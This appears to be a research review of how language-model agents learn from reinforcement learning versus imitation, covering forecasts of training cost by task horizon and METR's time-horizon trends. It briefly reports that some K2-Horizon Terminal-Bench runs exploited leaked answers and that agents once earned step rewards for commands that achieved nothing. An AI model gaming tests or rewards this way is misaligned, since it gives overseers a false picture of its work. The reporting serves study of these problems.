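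Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes a similar agent, which averages 23 reasoning steps per task. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, "almost entirely" through RL. The gain measures the effect of practice only if the starting model had the same search tools, because these tools help an agent even without practice.

Both developers also started from models that had already learned to reason. Deep research is a fine-tuned version of o3, and Fulford attributes much of its ability to analyse information to o3's own training. Sequoia Capital's *How OpenAI Built its Groundbreaking Deep Research Product ft. Isa Fulford* makes a claim close to the short-task view, that training on mathematics, science and coding had improved OpenAI's models in other areas before the team turned to browsing.

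Tobin thinks RL research around 2015 came too early, because there were no capable language models to build on. He thinks RL works well now because pretraining and SFT have already taught models so much. He still expects RL to be critical for building the most powerful agents.

### Recordings and practice together

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, publish more about their training. They generally combine examples with practice:

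- *Kimi K2* (2025) describes large-scale production of synthetic agent data, followed by RL in real and simulated environments.
- *GLM-5* (2026) describes a change of method. The developers had trained GLM-4.5's agents with outcome rewards and repeated self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. For GLM-5, they used RL on long and varied interactions to improve planning and self-correction.
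- *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports adding agent data as early as mid-training to improve coding.

Successive versions of these models have improved quickly, but too much changes between versions to measure the effect of practice. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 74.2% on Deep-SWE, a test of software engineering, compared with 54.4% for its predecessor. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, up from 1 trillion in Kimi K2, as well as a new architecture, better data and RL.

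Adding RL to a finished model is a cleaner test. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), GLM 4.6 practised customer-support work in a simulated environment called CoreCraft, with rewards based on lists of criteria. A single pass through the training tasks raised its success rate on new CoreCraft tasks by 11.4 percentage points. Its success rate also rose by 6.8 points on Toolathlon, where agents manage servers, grade coursework and synchronise databases. The share of tasks it solved in all three runs rose from 9.3% to 17.6%. The researchers compared runs from before and after training and found that the agent had become better at dividing up tasks and ordering the steps.

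That is more transfer than the average of about 3 points in the experiments with small models, and the agent clearly became more reliable. But GLM 4.6 was already a capable agent before it practised in CoreCraft, so the result shows that additional practice helps a capable agent, not how well the agent could have done without any practice.

### One model before and after RL

*K2-Horizon* (2026) gives a more complete record. It describes six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. The developers first trained the largest, with 375 billion parameters, on text, which during mid-training included recordings of agents. They then used RL to train three separate copies, one each for search, office work and tool use, and trained two more copies on reasoning and on following instructions. Finally, they merged all five into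 one model and fine-tuned it on recordings, mainly from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3.

| Test | After mid-training | After RL and merging | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (finding information online) | 59.2% | 68.1% | 72.8% |
| τ³-Banking (customer service at a bank) | 11.0% | 19.5% | 34.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 37.8% | 46.1% | 70.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 15.9% | 20.0% | 32.0% |

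The model could already do a lot before it had practised. RL and merging then account for about two thirds of its total improvement on BrowseComp, but only about a quarter on Terminal-Bench, where imitation contributed much more. The RL tasks included nothing like Terminal-Bench, so the comparison somewhat understates how much practice can help. Imitating the recordings also raised the model's score on questions without tools by 12 points, so it taught the model more than how to act as an agent. An audit found that 24 of the 500 successful Terminal-Bench runs had exploited leaked answers or similar flaws, and counting these as failures lowers the final score to 66.9%.

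The developers also studied how the agent behaved when a command seemed to hang. After mid-training, it fell into a loop in 12.9% of runs, trying to interrupt or close the program for at least five turns in a row. It often repeated commands exactly. After RL it rarely did so, and about half of the commands it did repeat were pauses to let the program finish, up from under 5%. But it still fell into interrupt loops in 11.6% of runs. SFT reduced this to below 1%, and by release nearly all the repeated commands were pauses.

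The training data help explain the effect of SFT. In the SFT recordings, the agent waited in 70.1% of the turns that followed unchanged output, but it waited in none of the 446 such turns in the terminal sessions from the last stage of mid-training. The RL tasks didn't use this kind of terminal session, yet the agent began to wait more often during RL. Imitation during SFT then made waiting its standard response to a stalled program.

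The agent's strategy also changed in less obvious ways. Between mid-training and release, the average Terminal-Bench run fell from 43.6 turns to 24.9. The share of turns the agent spent on checks fell from 17.4% to 11.7%, and it read more files for each one it wrote. Two stronger models, Fable-5 and GPT-5.5, checked about as rarely as the released agent. Checking more often is evidently not always better, though these counts don't measure how well the agents chose what to check.

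On the tasks it covered, RL seems to have extended what the model could do as well as making it more reliable. In office tasks, the success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 73.3% to 89.3%, and the share of tasks that none of 32 attempts solved fell from 9.3% to 1.9%. By contrast, in the experiments by Yue's group, which used no tools, RL models usually fell behind the originals when both had many attempts. However, 32 attempts is a small number, and the office figures come from the tasks used in training.

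Part of the improvement came from learning the format of tool calls rather than better strategy. At the start of training, 32.2% of the office runs contained a call that was malformed or named a tool that didn't exist. Such calls had almost disappeared within 30 steps.

The gains in search are less certain. The average reward rose from 55.4% to 61.8%, but those averages exclude runs that exceeded the length limit. If those runs count as failures, the average barely changed, from 47.6% to 47.9%.

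### Agents that skipped RL

Two other K2-Horizon models, with 32 and 36 billion parameters, went straight from mid-training to SFT. They scored 62.6% and 58.6% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 53.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at its medium setting. So even in late 2026, a model could become a competitive agent without trial and error of its own.

Practice may have helped more with customer service. The 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, which had an RL stage, scored 25.8% on τ³-Banking, slightly above the 24.1% of the 32-billion-parameter model without one. The two models had a similar amount of SFT, so RL might have made up for the difference in size. Anyone could test this by fine-tuning the smaller model without RL, because the developers released its checkpoints from every stage and the programs that generate the training data.

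Kimi K3, one of the two main sources of the SFT recordings, had been trained with RL. The 32- and 36-billion-parameter models therefore benefited from another model's trial and error, as the student models in *LIMI* and *SERA* did.

### What else changed

Agents also had better software by 2026, but most of their progress probably came from the models themselves. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues estimated that some techniques applied after pretraining, including better agent software, improved results by the same amount as using 10 to 100 times more computation in pretraining (cited by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues). For LATS, the estimate was about 10 times. More recent comparisons suggest that elaborate software no longer provides much advantage. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 with the coding software made by their own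 developers. Neither model did better with it than with METR's default software, which includes a simple ReAct loop from the era of prompted agents.

The causes of that progress are harder to separate. Models grew larger, their pretraining data improved, and developers trained them to reason on problems without tools. OpenAI reports using about ten times as much computation for o3's RL training as for o1's, but gives no separate figure for tasks with tools. The training text also changed. GPT-4's base model completed 5% of METR's tasks, while K2-Horizon's largest model completed 37.8% of Terminal-Bench before any RL. The tests are different, but a model that has read many recordings of agents starts with a large advantage over one that has read few or none.

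The history strongly supports the claim that developers used practice and that it helped. OpenAI, Moonshot and the developers of GLM all describe using it. Performance also improved when researchers added RL to an existing model, so model size and pretraining can't explain those gains. In K2-Horizon, though, imitation raised scores more than RL did on two of the three agent tests.

The evidence that agents needed practice is much weaker. Prompted agents were unreliable in 2023, but their models were also smaller or less well trained in other ways, so a lack of practice may not explain their failures. By 2026, models were commonly trained on recordings from practised agents. Even the strongest agents without an RL stage of their own had learned from such recordings, so their success doesn't show how well a model could do if no agent had ever practised.

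## Forecasts from the cost of training on long tasks

Before anyone had built a useful language-model agent, forecasters had to guess how much practice models would need. If a model can learn to manage a year-long project only by attempting year-long projects, training it will take far more computation than if it can learn most of what it needs from text and short exercises. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, called the length of the required training tasks her biggest source of uncertainty.

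### Cotra's formula

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She counted computation in basic arithmetic operations and estimated the total as

F × H × K·P^α.

- F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, the time in which it takes in as much data as a person does in one second. For a model that reads, that is three or four words.
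- H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in each data point.
- K·P^α is the number of data points needed to train a model with P parameters.

Epoch AI, a research group, describes effective horizon length as roughly the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. When a model predicts text, every word provides such a test, but when it runs a company, the test may take months. The task horizon instead counts a task's dependent steps. A task with hundreds of steps can have a short effective horizon if someone scores each step. The effective horizon can also be long for a task with few steps, if luck affects the result so much that it takes many attempts to tell whether a change helped.

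Cotra's example is a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. A person needs hours to learn a game well, so she set H to one hour, or 3,600 seconds. For a model with 3 billion parameters that performs 10¹¹ operations per subjective second, with K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, the formula gives

10¹¹ × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations,

or about $200 million at the price she assumed. If one second of play were enough to show whether the model had improved, the cost would be about $60,000.

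For transformative AI, Cotra considered three ranges of H:

| Case | Effective horizon length | Median estimate of training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ operations |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ |

The estimate for the long case is ten million times the estimate for the short one. For comparison, OpenAI trained GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, with about 10²³ operations. In her overall forecast, Cotra gave the short case a weight of 15%, the medium case 30% and the long case 20%, and divided the rest among other methods.

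She took the long case seriously because she thought the ability to learn might be the hardest thing to train. A model that could take over most jobs would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. The game-playing system AlphaStar had needed 400,000 years of simulated StarCraft, while professional players train for a few years. Evolution selected animals for the ability to learn over generations that lasted months or years, so telling which of two similar models learns better might also take months or years.

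That argument applies to an AI that can learn almost any job. An agent that only has to fix calendar software needs far less.

### How many lessons have to be long

Cotra also gave reasons why H might be short even for long tasks. For example, people can reward a behaviour now because they know it will pay off later, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth. Silver and Sutton object that such rewards limit the agent to what people already understand, but this limit matters less for ordinary work.

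A long task may also require only a few long lessons. Cotra imagines an agent with a complicated body that gets a reward only if it moves left for 10,000 steps. Learning to move takes many short lessons, while learning which way to go takes very few long ones. With N short lessons and M long ones, the average length is

(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M).

With a million short lessons and ten long ones, the average lesson is only 1.1 steps long. Something similar may have happened when OpenAI trained agents to play the game Dota. A match lasts about 20 minutes, but the agents played well after training with a horizon of about two minutes. Their fast, precise fighting made up for mediocre overall strategy.

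A few very long lessons can still take up most of the training time. Cotra considered a mixture in which a share q of all lessons last one second, the same share of the remainder last ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. If q is 20%, the average lesson lasts 4.4 years. If q is 80%, it lasts 15 minutes, and the longest lessons still take up more than half of the total time, although only about one lesson in two million is that long.

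By the same rule, the average falls to about nine seconds when q is 90%. Lessons that are ten times longer are then ten times rarer, so each length takes about the same amount of training time. The training time needed for long tasks therefore depends on whether the number of lessons a model needs falls faster than their length grows.

### Shah's calculation

Rohin Shah expected models to do most of their learning in pretraining, so they would have only a little left to learn from long tasks. He tried to estimate how much training on long tasks pretraining would replace, using a formula from research on models trained to predict ordinary text and then computer code. The formula estimates how much data from the second task the earlier training replaces.

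Shah assumed a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters that needs 10¹³ data points, and a long task with a horizon ten million times that of the short pretraining task. Let M be the computation needed to train this model on the pretraining task.

1. Training on the long task from scratch costs 10⁷ × M.
2. Suppose developers instead make the model c times larger and pretrain it on the short task. It needs c^0.8 times as much data, and each data point costs c times as much, so pretraining costs c^1.8 × M.
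3. According to the formula, pretraining replaces 19,000 × D^0.18 × N^0.38 long data points, where D is the number of long data points the model still trains on and N is its number of parameters. For pretraining to replace about 10¹³ of them, D has to be about 7.74 × 10¹⁷ × c^(−2.1).
4. Shah puts the cost of the remaining long training at 10⁷ × M × D/10¹³, which is 7.74 × 10¹¹ × c^(−2.1) × M.
5. The total, M × (c^1.8 + 7.74 × 10¹¹ × c^(−2.1)), is lowest when c is about 1,160. It is then about 6 × 10⁵ × M.

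Pretraining a much larger model would therefore cut the multiplier roughly 16-fold, from 10⁷ to about 6 × 10⁵. The model would need about 280 billion long data points instead of 10 trillion.

Shah called the calculation "super bogus". Nobody knows whether a formula for moving from text to code also applies to moving from text to long tasks, or to models this large. Slightly different constants could also change the answer enormously. He had already expected pretraining to save a factor of about a hundred, so the result didn't change his forecast much.

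The calculation also omits the larger model's extra computation from step 4, though it includes it in step 2. A model 1,160 times larger needs about 1,160 times as much computation per long data point. With this computation included, the second term shrinks with c^1.1 instead of c^2.1, and the lowest total is over 4 × 10⁷ × M, more than training on the long task from scratch. If developers keep the model at its original size, the formula gives a saving of about 13%.

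So the 16-fold saving doesn't follow, even from Shah's assumptions. But this result is weak evidence against the short-task view, because it depends almost entirely on the borrowed formula. Later agents provide more direct evidence. For example, K2-Horizon's largest model could do a good deal of command-line work before practising any.

### A hundred million long tasks

Daniel Kokotajlo made a bolder estimate in *AI Timelines*, a 2023 written debate by Habryka, Cotra and colleagues. He expected most training to use short lessons, with long tasks as a "cherry on top". If pretraining used 100 trillion data points, each a prediction of the next moment, he thought 100 million tasks of a million seconds (about 12 days) each would probably be enough, and perhaps fewer.

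In this example, only one lesson in a million is long. But if a short data point counts as one second, the two parts take equal time:

- Short lessons: 10¹⁴ × 1 second = 10¹⁴ seconds
- Long tasks: 10⁸ × 10⁶ seconds = 10¹⁴ seconds

Each part amounts to about 3 million years of experience. If a second of experience takes the same amount of computation in both, the long tasks take half of the computation. If a short data point is a single word, which a person reads in about a quarter of a second, the long tasks take four times as much computation as the short ones.

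Kokotajlo's claim is therefore compatible with a lot of practice. The saving is relative to a training run in which all 100 trillion data points last a million seconds, which would take 500,000 times as long as his mixture. The average data point in his mixture lasts about two seconds, which puts it in Cotra's short case.

By then, Cotra largely agreed. She wrote that short-horizon language models plus tinkering now looked like "the default", whereas in 2020 they had been one of several possibilities. She called this the biggest adjustment in her updated forecast. But she thought developers would need larger models and more tinkering than Kokotajlo expected, partly because models were still poor at learning from what they read in a prompt.

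Neither of them had measured how many long tasks a model needs to train on. Kokotajlo called his figure a claim, and the debate took place before developers had published much about practice with tools.

### Testing the link between length and cost

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) tested how the amount of training data needed grows with the horizon. The agent looked at handwritten digits and received a reward as soon as it named one correctly. The researchers made learning harder by having the algorithm also credit each reward to earlier, unrelated guesses. A setting called h, which ranged from 1 to 256, determined how far back the credit went.

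Misplaced credit adds noise to the updates. In the group's derivation, the variance of an update is approximately

Σ + Π × (h + 1/h − 2),

where Σ comes from the task and Π from the misplaced credit. At h = 1, the bracket is zero. At large values of h, it grows almost in proportion to h. Averaging over twice as many examples cancels twice as much variance, so the data needed should consist of a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to h. The number of guesses the agents needed to reach 99% accuracy followed this pattern closely, though less so for short horizons and larger models.

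Because of the fixed amount, training on longer horizons can take much less data than it would if the data grew in proportion to the horizon. Suppose a task needs a million examples plus 10,000 for each unit of h. Increasing h from 1 to 100 then only about doubles the data, from 1.01 million examples to 2 million. The data needed becomes nearly proportional to the horizon only when h is much larger, and Hilton's group doesn't know whether realistic tasks ever reach that point.

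The experiment avoided the main difficulties of long tasks. A wrong guess never affected the next digit, so the agent couldn't spend fifty steps pursuing a mistake, and it never had to explore to find its first reward. *h1*'s proof and the unstable training runs of Kim and colleagues suggest that both difficulties could make the amount of training needed grow much faster with task length.

Studies of ordinary games don't fill this gap. *How do agents learn with horizon length, or time of tasks?* explains that these studies usually keep a game's length fixed and measure how performance improves with more play. When games do get longer, it may be because the opponent is stronger, which also makes learning harder in other ways.

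In Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, Pablo Villalobos reviewed the wider evidence and tentatively concluded that forecasters can't use the hypothesis to estimate training computation. One reason is that curricula and pretraining let models do most of their learning on shorter tasks, so multiplying by the full horizon overstates the computation needed.

The other reason is that horizons are hard to measure. Someone learning to run a company gets useful feedback from meetings, sales and complaints long before the annual results, and nobody knows how much weight to give this earlier feedback. Researchers could instead measure how much data each task requires, but even leading laboratories have made mistakes in such experiments. Villalobos suggested estimating each phase of training separately, since pretraining has a very short horizon and later phases have longer ones, but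 he had not tested this.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, attributes the main error in Cotra's forecast to the speed at which algorithms improved. Effective computation, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Faster growth also makes disagreements about horizons less important, because developers would need about seven years to get from Cotra's short-horizon estimate to her long-horizon one, instead of about 13 at the expected rate.

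The retrospective also rules out Cotra's shortest horizons because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds. But this confuses effective horizon length with METR's time horizon, which measures how long a person would need for the tasks an AI can complete. A model might complete day-long tasks after training mostly on one-second lessons, as Kokotajlo expects.

### One bit per attempt

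Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, revived the cost argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). He looked at how much information a model can get from an attempt when the only feedback is whether the attempt succeeded.

Information theory measures the surprise of an event with probability p as −log₂ p bits. A coin toss, for example, has a surprise of one bit. If an agent succeeds with probability p, the average information in the result is

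I(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The slope of this function is log₂((1 − p)/p), which is positive when p is below 50%, zero at 50% and negative above it, so the maximum is at 50%, where I = ½ + ½ = 1 bit. An agent that fixes the calendar bug in half of its attempts gets one bit from each result, however many files it reads and tests it runs. At a success rate of 10%, it gets an average of 0.47 bits, and at 1% or 99% it gets only 0.08.

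Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of information for most of a pretraining run. An attempt of 10,000 tokens, a typical length for early reasoning models, provides at most one bit, while pretraining on 10,000 tokens provides about 30,000. Ord guesses that OpenAI's o3 wrote about a million tokens per attempt at tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Pretraining on that many tokens would provide about three million bits.

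Training an agent to be dependable is especially inefficient by this measure. An agent that already succeeds 99% of the time needs about 12 attempts to get one bit of information. If practice is necessary mainly for reliability, much of it has to happen when each attempt provides the least information.

Ord warns that these figures are upper limits on how much a model could learn, and that it may learn less. Some bits are also more useful than others. Much of what a model learns from text, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment, is nearly useless for any task, but the result of an attempt is almost always relevant.

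How much this limits practice depends on how much the model has to learn from it. Choosing the best of a thousand strategies that a model already knows takes only about ten bits, while describing a new strategy could take thousands. Zhai's RL run of 16,000 attempts could provide at most 16,000 bits, about as much as 5,000 tokens of pretraining text. Yet RL can change an agent's behavior quickly, as when malformed tool calls almost disappeared from K2-Horizon's office runs within 30 training steps. Ord's argument therefore fits well with the idea that practice mostly makes existing strategies more reliable, and it suggests that practice is an inefficient way to teach new ones.

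The bound also covers only what an agent can learn from the final result. An agent can learn from the files it opens and the error messages it causes too, as the models in *Agent Learning via Early Experience* did.

Ord suspects that the shortage of information will limit how broadly practice improves a model. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects at once, while practice made DeepMind's early game-playing agents superhuman only at single Atari games. Learning one game usually made it harder for them to learn another. If he is right, developers will have to pay for practice in each kind of work separately.

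Ord also used benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* to estimate how quickly the returns from RL training diminish. Developers typically needed 10,000 times more computation for RL training to match the gain from using 100 times more computation to answer a question. Scarce information can't fully explain the diminishing returns. If every attempt taught the model equally little, all gains would require a lot of computation, but later ones wouldn't necessarily require more than earlier ones. Attempts that grow longer during training could partly explain the pattern, because the model then generates more tokens for each bit of information it learns from. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on RL scaling and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast.

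### Waiting for the reward

Long attempts take time as well as computation. In his 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that this would slow progress in computer use. An agent learning to prepare a tax return might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had done the task correctly. It would also have to process images of the screen, which takes more computation than processing text.

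Suppose training needs 1,000 updates, and each one uses attempts made after the previous update:

| Length of an attempt | Minimum training time |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 7 days |
| 2 hours | 83 days |
| 1 week | 19 years |

Running more attempts in parallel doesn't shorten these times, but it makes each update more informative. A thousand two-hour attempts run at once can provide up to 1,000 bits in two hours. In the experiment by Hilton's group, larger batches could cancel the additional noise from a longer horizon, so training needed more computation but not necessarily more updates. Developers can also update the model while other attempts are still running, which avoids waiting but means that some of the data come from a slightly older version of the model.

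Agents can also work faster than people. Cotra assumed that long-horizon training would be practical only if the model ran at thousands of steps per second, so that several years of experience might take a few hours. Running faster helps when an agent is writing a proof or playing a simulated game. It helps less when the agent has to wait for a slow test suite, and hardly at all when it has to wait for a customer to answer an email.

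Developers can get more information from each attempt with denser rewards. If ten checks each have an independent 50% chance of passing, their results provide ten bits, compared with one bit from a single such check. A numerical score could in principle provide even more, although Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few bits of it. Checks on early steps also provide feedback before the attempt ends. But developers have to write these checks, and rewards for steps can backfire, as when agents earned a bonus for commands that ran but achieved nothing.

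A model trained by imitation gets feedback on every action. In some of their experiments, Nie and colleagues gave the model 800 recorded actions to learn from at each task length, which came to 200 four-step tasks or 50 sixteen-step tasks. If the model had instead received one reward per task, based on the outcome, it would have had 200 results to learn from on the short tasks and 50 on the long ones.

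Curricula reduce training time and also avoid success rates near zero, where attempts provide almost no information. If the time limit increases during training, as in *KLong*, most updates can use short attempts. If only 50 of the 1,000 updates use two-hour attempts and the rest use ten-minute ones, the minimum training time falls from 83 days to about 11.

Ryan Greenblatt replied to Patel that developers would make up for inefficient learning by using many environments and a lot of computation. They can afford this because they train a model once and then run many copies of it, so every copy benefits from practice that would benefit only one worker if a person did it.

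Long attempts haven't stopped progress in computer use, which has improved quickly since Patel's essay, but developers don't publish how much of their training used such attempts. The ease of checking results may matter as much as the delay in getting them. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI agents can complete easy-to-verify software tasks about 20 times longer than those in METR's tests. These tasks may also be easier in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

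### What each position predicts

The three positions lead to different expectations about what happens when developers want agents to handle longer tasks:

| Position | Computation | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with tools is required | Grows at least in proportion to task length, and faster if long attempts rarely succeed | Developers have to wait for full-length attempts at each new length |
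| Text and examples are enough | Goes mostly to pretraining and to producing recordings | Short once good recordings exist |
| Short tasks do most of the work | Goes mostly to text and short exercises, with a limited number of long attempts | Mostly confined to a final stage of long tasks |

Suppose an agent became reliable at one-hour tasks after 10,000 attempts, and its developer now wants it to handle ten-hour tasks. If it needs another 10,000 attempts, the practice will take ten times as many hours as before. If it needs 1,000, the practice will take the same number of hours, and if it needs 100, a tenth as many. An agent that learns from recordings might need no attempts of its own, but another agent or a person would first have to spend ten hours on each recording.

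These predictions assume that other methods don't improve. Better pretraining could reduce the number of attempts an agent needs at every task length, so a drop in that number wouldn't by itself show that training on short tasks had taught the agent to handle long ones. To test that, developers would have to start from the same model and measure how many attempts it needs to become equally reliable at tasks of one, ten and a hundred hours. They would also have to keep the kind of work the same, because a hundred-hour project usually requires knowledge that a one-hour task doesn't.

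## Forecasts from measured trends in agent performance

Forecasters outside the AI companies can't run that experiment, but they can track how fast agents improve and at what kinds of work. Each position predicts something different:

- If practice with tools is required, agents should improve about as fast as developers can supply tasks and computation for RL. Progress should be fastest where software can check the results, and it should slow down as tasks get longer.
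- If text and examples are enough, a model with strong general abilities could become a capable agent suddenly, after light tuning.
- If short tasks do most of the work, agents should manage long tasks soon after they master short ones of the same kind.

### METR's time horizon

Forecasters rely heavily on METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then fits a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures. Such a curve can be written as

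probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An agent with h = 8 hours and b = 2/3 completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it.

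Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

In January 2026, METR published a list of the time-horizon measure's limits, written by one of the original study's main authors. A time horizon is not the length of time an agent can work alone, since agents usually finish tasks much faster than people. It also doesn't show which tasks people can safely delegate, because some jobs require success rates of 98% or more. Measuring a horizon at 99% reliability would take about 300 varied tasks of each length, with almost no flaws.

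Time horizons are similar for software and mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and well defined, and none involves working with a person over several turns. It is therefore unclear how well an agent with a three-year horizon would do on a three-year project with colleagues and a manager.

METR's series mostly measures performance on tasks that software can grade. Any such task can also serve as an RL environment, and developers train their models extensively on these tasks. The series may therefore overstate how well agents do on work that is harder to practise.

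The METR author still stands by the long-run trend, in which time horizons double every six to seven months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent analysis, supports this. Allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although a systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

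### Whether growth sped up

Growth in time horizons seems to have sped up around the time practice with tools became common. *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision of the series by METR (2026), gives a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole period (3.6-fold growth a year) and 130.8 days since 2023 (6.9-fold). Starting from a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, agents would reach a month of human work (167 hours) in early 2028 at the slower rate, or in mid-2027 at the faster one.

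Part of the apparent speed-up may come from the measure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through the easy range in 2023 and 2024, so their horizons would have grown quickly then even if their abilities were improving at a steady rate.

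That can't explain fast growth in 2025, when the leading models' horizons were already past 30 minutes. But measurements at those lengths have other problems. Human times for most of the longer tasks are only estimates, so a consistent error in them could distort the trend. In March 2026, METR also corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent horizons more than earlier ones. The correction lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling.

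Ryan Greenblatt had thought that a large increase in RL might bring time horizons of eight hours by August 2025, but he reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that this hadn't happened. Horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, but there were no very large jumps, despite much more RL and several much larger training runs. This fits gradual gains from practice better than the idea that light tuning suddenly turns a strong model into an agent. However, each new model combines many changes, so a sudden gain from one of them might not stand out.

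If RL did cause the speed-up, the gain could have been temporary. A developer that uses 1% of its training computation for RL can increase that amount a hundredfold while only about doubling the total. After that, RL computation can grow only as fast as the total, so progress should slow down.

No such slowdown is visible in the 2026 data. By April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) assumed a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months instead of 5.5. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) summarises METR's November report on an 11-week investigation of progress at Anthropic. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained about 29 points a year on a combined index of mostly checkable tests, 1.9 times the earlier rate of about 15. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

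METR concluded that changes in the growth of training computation couldn't explain the faster progress, although the public report omits the supporting evidence. METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the speedup came from AI helping with the research. If so, continued fast growth doesn't show that the gains from RL have lasted, because AI assistance may have replaced them.

### Easier doublings and slower practice

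Some forecasters expect growth to become superexponential, meaning each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. One argument for this is that someone who can manage a one-week project already has many skills that an hour's work doesn't require, and may need few new ones to manage a ten-week project.

The ability to recover from mistakes could have this effect. Suppose an agent makes one serious mistake per hour of human-equivalent work and fails to repair a share u of them. If the mistakes are independent, it completes a t-hour task with probability e^(−ut), and its time horizon is ln 2 / u hours:

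| Mistakes the agent fails to repair | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 20% | 3.5 hours |
| 15% | 4.6 hours |
| 10% | 6.9 hours |
| 5% | 13.9 hours |
| 1% | 69 hours |

Cutting the share of mistakes that an agent fails to repair from 20% to 15% adds about an hour to its horizon, while cutting it from 10% to 5% doubles the horizon. If the agent repaired every mistake, its horizon would have no limit.

This calculation assumes that agents make the same kinds of mistakes on long projects as on short ones. A week's trial at a job is a fairly good guide to how a person will do over several years. It is a worse guide for AI, because models already pass many short work tests for jobs they can't do. A long project may require an agent to choose goals, remember why it made a decision months ago or persuade a colleague, and the first week may not test any of these.

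Progress could slow, however, because full-length attempts take more resources as tasks get longer. If models need separate practice for each longer kind of task, each doubling of task length will take more work than the last.

In Fithian's analysis of METR's tasks, each doubling of human time beyond 30 minutes adds about the same amount of difficulty for AI. Later doublings show no sign yet of being easier, but the longest tasks in the analysis may be too short to reveal such a change.

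### Very long tasks with easy checks

Greenblatt thinks superexponential growth has already begun on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. In his 2026 essay for Redwood Research, he estimated a roughly 20-fold gap between these tasks and METR's, and put the time horizon on the easily checked tasks between a month and several years. That estimate was for models publicly available as of March, with good supporting software and a budget comparable to the cost of human labour. He thought the horizon at 90% reliability was much shorter, perhaps hours or days.

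He tested agents on two software projects that he thought would take a person 3 to 30 years. With some guidance and reminders, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. Their code was poor, and they sometimes chose the wrong priorities or wanted to stop too early. But bad decisions rarely ruined the project, and the agents got far because they could write a set of tests, improve the program until it passed more of them, and repeat.

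The short-task view explains this well. Good tests turn a year of programming into thousands of short repairs, each with a clear result. An agent that has learned to make such repairs can keep making them without having practised on year-long projects.

Easy checking could help agents in two ways. Developers can use the checks as rewards in RL, and agents can use them to correct themselves as they work. Greenblatt tried to separate these effects by comparing tasks that agents can check themselves, tasks that only developers can check, and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. His impression was that agents do much better on the first kind than on the second, and that the difference between the second and third is much smaller.

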